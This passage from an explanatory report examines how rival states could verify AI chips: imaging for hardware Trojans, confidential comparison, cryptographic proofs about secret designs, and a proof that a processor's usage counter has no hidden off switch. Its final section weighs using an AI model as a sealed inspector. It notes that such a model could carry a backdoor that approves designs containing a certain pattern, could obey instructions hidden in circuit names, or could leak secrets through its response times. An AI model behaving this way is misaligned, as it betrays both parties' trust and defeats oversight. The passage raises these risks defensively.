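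To test whether such pairs matter, the researchers swapped a few cells in the design of a small processor and disabled one of its basic security checks. They did not manufacture the altered design. Judging by the pictures in the dataset, an examiner would have had practically no chance of seeing the difference.

The same group also developed a better search method, which found all the changes planted in 2023 and raised fewer false alarms on three of the four chips. For the identical pairs, the group recommends that designers tell the design software not to use those cells. An attacker could still insert them, but they would stand out from the cells around them. Excluding nine types of cell from the 28-nanometre design increased its area by 0.013% and its power use by 0.022%, so an agreement could reasonably require excluding them.

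Dorschel and colleagues assumed an attacker, such as a dishonest employee with access to the files, who can only swap one cell for another. A foundry acting on its government's orders could do far more, such as changing the chemical treatment of a few transistors, which alters how they behave but not their shape. Some microscopes can detect this, but using them across a whole die would be slow and expensive. Dorschel and colleagues concede that no practical defence exists against an attacker with unlimited control over manufacturing. Rival states would have to worry about that kind of attacker, so a clean result from imaging would make cheating less likely but would not rule it out.

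### X-rays

Cutting up a chip destroys it, so the owner can always say that the other chips are different. X-rays could in principle show the inside of a chip and leave it working. Dorschel and colleagues note that the X-ray methods so far either can't show fine enough detail or need a synchrotron, a particle accelerator usually the size of a large building.

The best-known results come from the Paul Scherrer Institute in Switzerland. In 2017 its researchers imaged part of an Intel processor at a resolution of about 15 nanometres, and in 2024 they reached about 4 nanometres on a piece of a 7-nanometre AMD processor. The closest wires in a 3-nanometre process are roughly 23 nanometres apart, centre to centre, so a resolution of 4 nanometres would be enough to trace them. But the 2024 sample was only a few thousandths of a millimetre wide, and the researchers had cut it out of the chip.

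In 2019 the institute showed that it could also image a small area of a flat chip without cutting that area out, although it first had to grind away most of the silicon behind it. Imaging a circle 40 micrometres across at a resolution of 19 nanometres reportedly took about 60 hours. At that speed an 814-square-millimetre die would take more than 4,000 years, and a laboratory would have to work some 50,000 times faster to finish in a month. X-ray imaging is therefore more useful for examining one suspicious spot than for checking a whole processor.

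### Whose secrets the comparison exposes

The comparison needs a reference, normally the layout file. A designer may not be free to share that file, either because it contains blocks licensed from other firms or because the foundry requires secrecy. *ZTEE*, by the blockchain research company Flashbots, explains that foundries give designers a kit containing the standard cells and the rules of the process. The kit reveals something about how the foundry works, so designers have to keep it secret, along with any layout they make from it. The most advanced process with an open kit is a 130-nanometre one, and making the same chip on it could cost 20 times as much as at 28 nanometres.

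The Bochum method, however, doesn't need the full file. It uses the position and type of each cell, and the team published reduced layouts with the names disguised. It takes its examples of each cell from the chip itself, so the examiner doesn't need the foundry's drawings. A designer could hand over a list of cells without the wiring. An expert could still learn a good deal from the list, such as how much of the die is memory, but would find it much harder to copy the circuit.

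A full set of layer pictures would show the foundry's transistors and also let someone reconstruct the circuit without a layout file. This matters mainly for chips that are not on public sale.

### Ways to compare without handing over the file

A neutral laboratory could receive the chips from the inspecting party and the layout file from the designer, and report only whether they match. Both sides would have to trust its staff, who would know the designer's secrets and probably some of the foundry's. Few organisations have the equipment and skill, and most of those that do also work for chip companies or governments. Germany's Federal Criminal Police Office took part in the Bochum study, so the expertise is not confined to chipmakers, but China might not regard a German police laboratory as neutral. The parties could send chips from the same batch to two laboratories, one chosen by each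 side. If the results disagreed, the parties would know that something was wrong but not who was at fault, and the designer would have to trust both laboratories with its file.

The parties could instead put the microscope and a computer in a room that they guard together. The designer would bring the layout file, nobody could take data out, and inspectors would see only the cells that the software had flagged. At the 2023 error rate for 28-nanometre chips, they would see about one cell in 4,000, scattered across the die, which would reveal little about the architecture. But whoever wrote the software could make it flag the most interesting circuits or ignore a Trojan, so both sides would need to read the program and check the computer, much as they would with a warhead detector. The arrangement would also have to last for months, and somebody would need to destroy the pictures and the computer's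 memory afterwards.

A third option is for inspectors to choose small regions of the die at random and see the layout of only those regions. The designer would first have to fix the whole file with a cryptographic commitment, so that it could not change the layout after learning which regions the inspectors had picked. This works well against large deviations. If a chip had undeclared circuits in 20 separate regions, inspectors who looked at a tenth of the die would have about an 88% chance of seeing at least one. But the chance of finding a Trojan of two or three cells in one place is only the share of the die that inspectors see, so for a 90% chance the designer would have to reveal 90% of the layout. Inspectors would do better to concentrate on the circuits that matter most, such as those that hold keys or control firmware updates, but these are also the ones a designer is most reluctant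 to show. Cryptographers are working on ways to prove claims about a layout file without revealing any of it.

Finally, an examiner can compare two chips with each other instead of with the design file. Baker and colleagues suggest comparing new devices with known ones as an approximate check on a chip's performance. If an agreement permits only certain chips, inspectors could keep a few approved ones under joint seal and compare later production with them. An AI processor also contains more than a hundred copies of the same processing block, so a change to one copy should stand out.

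Comparing copies of a chip with one another would still miss a Trojan present in every copy. If China had compared its H20s with ones bought abroad and found no difference, it would have learned only that it was not getting a special version.

### More effort for more important chips

Ilhan, Withers and colleagues at Oxford accept that none of these techniques is enough on its own. *Verifiable Semiconductor Manufacturing* covers the ways someone could tamper with a chip, from design to the end of manufacturing, and the available countermeasures. They conclude that verifiers should combine several layers of checks and spend the most effort on the chips where a successful attack would do the most harm. They argue that such a system could work even between geopolitical rivals if neutral third parties ran the checks.

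The case for combining several inspection methods is strong because they miss different things. Power measurements can detect a large circuit that rarely activates, while imaging can find an added cell that uses almost no power. The case for neutral verifiers is less settled. Someone has to pay them, train them and give them access, and the parties would also have to agree on which chips are important. The United States might want the closest checks on Chinese AI processors, while China might want them on American chips in its power grid.

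An agreement on AI hardware could apply the idea roughly like this:

| Chip | Checks |
|---|---|
| Phone and car chips | The manufacturer's own tests, and enough measurement to show that they are not AI chips |
| AI processors | A quick electrical check of every chip, and imaging of selected regions on a few |
| Security chips that enforce the agreement | Tests by both sides, and full imaging of chips picked at random |

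*Out-of-Band Power Side-Channel Detection for Semiconductor Supply Chain Integrity at Scale* (2026) proposes a method that might serve as the quick check. A machine measures each chip's power use and flags any that behave oddly, and the laboratory examines only those under its microscopes. This is better than picking chips at random when only some are bad. If a foundry had altered 1% of its chips, inspectors picking at random would have to take about 300 apart for a 95% chance of finding an altered one. If it had put the Trojan in the masks, every chip made with them would carry it. Inspectors would then need to examine only one chip under the microscope, but the power check might find nothing odd, because all the chips would behave alike.

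For the security chips, *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) describes a stricter regime. An international body would lock the fab's machines so that they could make only the agreed design, and would have to authorise any change. Someone other than the manufacturer would test the chips, and a random few would be fully imaged. To insert a back door, an attacker would need to tamper with several machines unnoticed, steer the altered batches to a testing site it controlled, and still hope the final sample missed them.

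Imaging is much more practical for small chips. A 4-square-millimetre security chip made at 28 nanometres would take about six days to image at the speed of the 2023 study. Flashbots thinks that some foundries might open their kits for processes of that age, since these no longer give them much of a lead. The designer could then publish the whole layout, and anyone could check the chip against it. But the AI processor next to it would still be secret, and a back door there might let its owner bypass the security chip.

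## Cryptographic proofs about secret chip designs

A chip designer could prove some things about a circuit without showing its layout. Cryptographers have built working systems for this, mostly intended for commercial buyers, but have tested them only on circuits far smaller than an AI processor.

### A buyer who cannot look inside

A chip designer that licenses a circuit block from a company such as Arm wants to check it before paying, while the seller fears that the buyer will copy the block and never pay. The buyer has secrets too, because its questions could reveal what product it is planning. Liu, Judson and colleagues (2026), in *BlindMarket*, describe a system that protects both:

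1. The seller turns each block in its catalogue into a logical formula. Every signal in every clock cycle becomes a variable that is either true or false, and the circuit becomes a list of rules about those variables. The seller also gives the buyer a short dictionary that matches some of the variables to named signals.
2. The buyer writes the property it wants to check as another formula. For example, a three-bit counter should return to zero after a reset. If variable 1 is the reset signal and variables 2, 3 and 4 are the counter's bits one cycle later, the property is "1 is false, or 2, 3 and 4 are all false".
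3. The seller scrambles all its formulas with random bits. The buyer fetches one of them by oblivious transfer, a procedure that delivers one item from a list without showing the sender which.
4. The two sides' computers unscramble the formula inside a joint encrypted computation. They then search for values that satisfy

*D and not P*

where *D* is the formula for the design and *P* is the property. Any such values describe a case in which the circuit breaks the property. If there are none, the property holds for the clock cycles that the formula covers.

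For the joint computation, one party prepares an encrypted version of the solving program, in which each wire has two random keys, one for 0 and one for 1. The other party runs the program with one key per wire and cannot tell which bit each key stands for. Both sides can read only the final answer.

An ordinary solver saves time by skipping rules that no longer matter. The encrypted solver has to process the whole formula at every step, since skipping a rule would reveal something about it. This makes large circuits very slow. Liu and colleagues tested 13 circuits, including these five:

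| Circuit | Variables and rules | Solving time | Variables and rules after pruning | Solving time after pruning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small arbiter, which decides who may use a shared resource | 154 and 387 | 5 minutes | 154 and 387 | 5 minutes |
| Arbiter for four requests | 1,289 and 5,026 | 4.3 hours | 1,289 and 5,026 | 4.2 hours |
| Debugging controller | 2,186 and 13,844 | 4.1 days | 2,103 and 13,756 | 4.0 days |
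| Large arbiter | 2,781 and 5,705 | No answer after 38 days | 296 and 421 | 8 minutes |
| Memory controller | 5,183 and 12,943 | 37 days | 268 and 458 | 5 minutes |

The 37 days are probably an extrapolation, because the reported times for the full memory controller all work out to exactly 731.423 seconds per step. The same search took 38 seconds without encryption, so encryption made it about 84,000 times slower. Each step required an encrypted circuit of around 3 billion gates. At 32 bytes per gate, the two computers would exchange about 96 gigabytes per step, or more than 400 terabytes in total.

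Pruning removes the parts of a circuit that cannot affect the property. It helped greatly with the memory controller but hardly at all with the debugging controller. A second shortcut is to try values for control signals such as "reset" first, because fixing their values makes many other signals irrelevant. This reduced the time for the small arbiter from nearly two hours to five minutes.

Both shortcuts reveal some information. To prune a circuit, the seller must know which signal the buyer is asking about, although the buyer can hide its real interest by also asking about other blocks. To put the control signals first, the buyer needs a list of them in order of priority. Liu and colleagues argue that this list does not reveal the circuit's structure, but it seems to show which variables are control signals and roughly how they are nested. The buyer also learns the size of the formula and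 the signals in the dictionary.

Rival states would have a more serious problem, because BlindMarket protects secrets only if both sides follow the procedure. The seller does the pruning alone, so a dishonest seller could remove the gates that contain a Trojan. It could also add two contradictory rules, such as "variable 9 is true" and "variable 9 is false". No values would then satisfy the formula, so the circuit would appear to pass every check.

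### Proofs that a dishonest designer cannot forge

*Proving Circuit Functional Equivalence in Zero Knowledge* (Shen, Huang and Jin, 2026) describes a system meant to prevent planted contradictions. A designer commits to a secret circuit and proves that it gives the same outputs as a public specification for every possible input. The designer must also prove that at least one set of values satisfies the secret formula, which rules out a contradiction inside it, and that the secret and public formulas share no variables except the circuit's inputs and outputs.

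These checks still seem to allow a different trick, in which a designer adds a rule that fixes one input at 0. Some values would still satisfy the formula, but the proof would cover only half of the possible inputs. A buyer would notice once the sale goes through, because the seller then opens the commitment. An inspector would never see the formula, so a designer under an agreement would also have to prove that it had built the formula gate by gate from a complete circuit.

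The method is slow even for tiny circuits. Shen and colleagues' faster version took 20 seconds for a circuit that multiplies two 4-bit numbers, 160 seconds for 5-bit numbers and 24 minutes for 6-bit numbers. Each added bit made it eight or nine times slower. If that continued, a 16-bit multiplier would take tens of thousands of years, and an AI processor contains thousands of multipliers. For the 4-bit and 5-bit circuits, the proof took about 2,500 times as long as an ordinary check. Shen and colleagues suggest dividing large designs into modules, which would help a great deal, but the designer would then also have to prove that the modules fit together as claimed. The verifier learns the number of gates and the length of the proof.

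*Pythia* (Mouris and Tsoutsos, 2020) describes an earlier system that relies on tests instead. The buyer chooses the test inputs, and the seller runs a public program that simulates the circuit one gate at a time from the seller's secret list of gates. A zero-knowledge proof shows that the seller ran the program correctly. The program also produces a digest, a short code calculated from the list of gates, so the buyer can tell whether the seller used the same circuit in every test.

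Mouris and Tsoutsos tried this on a standard set of small circuits, the largest of which had 3,632 wires. They used a machine with 96 virtual processor cores and 748 gigabytes of memory. To run the work in parallel, they divided each circuit into pieces of nine gates, because larger pieces would have needed too much memory.

Like ordinary factory tests, these would almost certainly miss a Trojan's trigger. If the trigger is one particular 64-bit number, a billion random inputs have about one chance in 18 billion of including it. *zk-Sherlock*, a follow-up by Mouris, Gouert and Tsoutsos, looks for signs of the trigger. As Shen and colleagues explain, it measures how often each signal in the secret circuit changes, since a trigger should hardly ever change. A designer who knew the threshold for flagging a signal could presumably avoid detection by making the trigger change slightly more often.

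By 2023 the same researchers considered such proofs to need too much computation for realistic circuits. In *MPℓ◦C*, Mouris, Gouert and Tsoutsos proposed giving the buyer a "locked" circuit, with extra gates that make it malfunction without a secret key. The two sides test it together, without revealing the key or the test inputs, and learn only whether it passed. This was more than a hundred times faster than an earlier method based on encrypted inputs, and one version also protects against a party that breaks the rules. But the buyer keeps the locked circuit, and researchers have broken many earlier kinds of lock, so a rival government could store the circuit until someone finds a way to break this one.

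### A new chip that proves its answers to an old one

All of these systems check a chip's design. *Verifiable ASICs* (Wahby, Howald and colleagues, 2016) instead describes a way to check a chip's calculations. (An ASIC is a chip built for one task.) In the paper, a government orders a fast chip from an advanced foreign fab it cannot trust and a slow one from an older fab it trusts. The fast chip must prove the result of each calculation to the slow one.

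The slow chip sends the fast chip random challenges about the intermediate results, layer by layer. The fast chip's responses must be consistent with each other, the input and the final result. A false result has only a tiny chance of passing these checks, whatever the foreign fab did to the fast chip.

The arrangement makes sense only if checking a result takes fewer resources than calculating it on the trusted chip. Wahby and colleagues found that this required a technology gap of more than a decade between the fabs and a calculation with tens of thousands of operations. They modelled a trusted 350-nanometre chip and an untrusted 7-nanometre one, using simulations and published measurements, and did not manufacture either. For a common signal-processing calculation with 1,024 inputs, the pair roughly matched the trusted chip working alone. For larger ones, the pair did two to three times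 better, but still used orders of magnitude more resources than the untrusted chip would without checks.

The method also works best for calculations made up of additions and multiplications in a special number system. AI processors use ordinary low-precision numbers, and translating between the two could cancel out the savings.

A chip that gives correct answers might also leak data or carry out extra calculations that nobody asked it to report. Wahby and colleagues therefore assume that the fast chip can communicate only with the slow one, a restriction that would be impractical for a processor in a large data centre. The method might suit a small task such as adding up a chip's usage, but it could not show that the chip has no hidden capacity.

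### Proving that a secret chip counts its work

Suppose an agreement allows an AI processor only if it counts the clock cycles in which its multipliers run. A signal called *busy* is 1 during each of those cycles, and whenever it is 1, a counter must go up by one. Inspectors read the counter from time to time. The rule for the counter is public, and the rest of the design is secret.

The last bit of a binary counter flips each time the count goes up by one. The table compares an honest design with one that has a hidden off switch.

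| *Busy* | Last bit before | Last bit required after | Honest design | Hidden switch on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The designer has to prove that no combination of signals in the committed design, including the secret ones, breaks the rule. If the design includes the off switch, the last two rows break the rule, so the designer cannot produce a valid proof. If the proof succeeds, inspectors learn that the counter follows the rule but almost nothing about the circuits around it.

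The proof has to cover more than a few clock cycles. Liu and colleagues checked their circuits for between one and seven cycles, and the two largest for only one. At a billion cycles a second, seven cycles take seven billionths of a second, but a Trojan could stay inactive for weeks. The designer could instead prove that the rule holds for a single cycle starting from every possible state of the chip. Every cycle starts from one of those states, so the proof would cover them all. A design that follows the rule in practice might occasionally fail this test, because the possible states include some that the real chip can never reach.

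Showing that *busy* covers every multiplier is harder, because a designer could add a second group that isn't connected to the counter. An agreement could also limit the total number of gates. A program like Pythia's already reads the whole list of gates to calculate its digest, so it could count them at the same time and report only whether the total was below the limit. That would restrict hidden capacity only roughly, since a clever designer can get more work out of the same number of gates. The proof would also be enormous. Nvidia's H100 has about 80 billion transistors, while the largest circuit in the Pythia tests had a few thousand wires.

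For the proof to mean anything, the parties would have to settle several things beforehand:

- They need to write the rule in exact logic and define every signal in it. "Counts its work" is too vague if they disagree about what work is.
- The designer has to commit to the entire design before production, including blocks it has licensed from other companies.
- They need an agreed method for turning the layout file into a formula. This includes the function of every standard cell, or the designer could describe an off switch as a harmless filler. The foundry would have to help with its secret cell library.
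- They must decide which starting states and how many clock cycles the proof covers.
- They need rules for firmware, since an update might reset the counter or send work around it.
- They should agree on what the proof may reveal, such as the number of gates.
- Both sides have to examine the cryptographic software, including the part that generates random numbers.

### From the file to the silicon

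Even a flawless proof would apply only to the design file, not to the chips. The fab could make its masks from a different file and keep the verified one in its archive. It could also add an off switch after the design was finished, with or without the designer's knowledge. Rival states could not assume that the fab manufactures the design faithfully, although Wahby and colleagues point out that research on checking designs generally makes that assumption.

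A laboratory could link the proof to the manufactured chips by imaging a random sample of them and comparing the images with the same committed file that the designer used for the proof. Inspectors would have to choose the sample from the fab's complete output, because otherwise the fab could set aside a few chips that match the file. The laboratory should compare cells and connections instead of exact shapes, because foundries routinely adjust the shapes before making the masks.

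The laboratory would need to image every layer, not just the transistors, around the counter and along the wires that feed it. The proof depends on how the gates are connected, and a fab could disable the counter by leaving out one wire. Imaging this area is much less work than imaging the whole die, and the designer would have to reveal only that part of the layout. Inspectors would still need to sample the rest of the die for multipliers that are not in the file, and even then imaging could miss some changes.

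In *A Touch of Evil*, Mavroudis, Cvrcek and colleagues (2017) suggest a way to use chips that nobody can fully check. They built a security device from 120 chips and divided each secret key among several of them, so that no chip ever held the whole key. The key stays safe as long as at least one chip in the group is trustworthy. If each supplier's chips have a 10% chance of being untrustworthy, using three suppliers gives a 99.9% chance that at least one supplier's chips are trustworthy, provided the faults are independent.

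The device also works if every chip is compromised, as long as those responsible don't cooperate, which could make it useful between rivals. For example, an American chip and a Chinese chip could sign the counter's reports together, and neither government could forge a signature without the other's chip. However, either government could block the reports by disabling its chip. The signatures also wouldn't show that the counter was accurate.

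### A sealed inspector

An ordinary program or an AI model could instead read the secret files inside a sealed computer and return only a verdict. The two sides would then erase or destroy everything else. Scher and Thiergart mention a similar idea for testing AI models. They think an AI system trusted by both sides could check complex properties without revealing secrets, but only if AI technology develops favourably. AI models have become much better at analysing code and proving theorems since they wrote this in 2024, so trust is now probably a bigger obstacle than ability.

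A sealed computer would be faster because the checker can read the unencrypted design inside it. A search like the one on the memory controller would take seconds instead of weeks. An AI model could also answer questions that are hard to write as a formula, such as whether anything in the design looks like an attempt to bypass the counter. It could compare a fab's production logs with its declared output without revealing any of the recipe. The two sides can then erase the model's copy of the recipe by destroying the only computer that held it, whereas they can't erase a human engineer's memory of one.

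The first difficulty is finding hardware that both sides trust. Scher and Thiergart discuss processors that run only code both sides have approved, but doubt that existing AI chips could withstand attack by a determined government. As with the warhead detectors, each side would suspect the other of rigging the device. The warhead researchers could use a very simple old processor, but a capable AI model needs advanced chips, which probably come from one of the companies under inspection. An ordinary checking program could run on much older and simpler chips, so it would be the better choice wherever it is sufficient.

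Whoever trained the AI model might also have taught it to approve any design that contains a certain pattern, and neither side could reliably detect this by examining the model's billions of numerical settings. A designer could also hide instructions to the model in circuit names or comments. The parties can guard against both problems if they can write their question as a formula. The model then searches for a mathematical proof, and a small, conventional program in the same sealed computer checks it, so the two sides have to trust the small program but not the model. They would not have this protection for a vague question like "Does this look suspicious?"

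Even the verdict can leak secrets, because seven yes-or-no questions, each chosen based on the previous answers, are enough to determine a yield to within one percentage point. A dishonest model could also leak information through its response times. The parties would therefore have to agree on a short list of questions in advance and have the computer release every answer at a fixed time.

A sealed computer that receives only a file is no better than a cryptographic proof at showing what the fab made. To do better, it would also need the microscope pictures.

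Finally, the parties would need a procedure for handling a result of "violation". Suppose one design in 1,000 breaks the rules, and the model catches it but also wrongly rejects 1% of the compliant designs. Of every 11 designs it rejected, about ten would be compliant. A government could plausibly call any particular rejection a mistake, and the evidence would already be gone. It would be safer to keep the computer sealed until the designer had a chance to appeal. A second model, chosen by the other side, could then repeat the check. If it also rejected the design, the designer would have to show inspectors the part in question.
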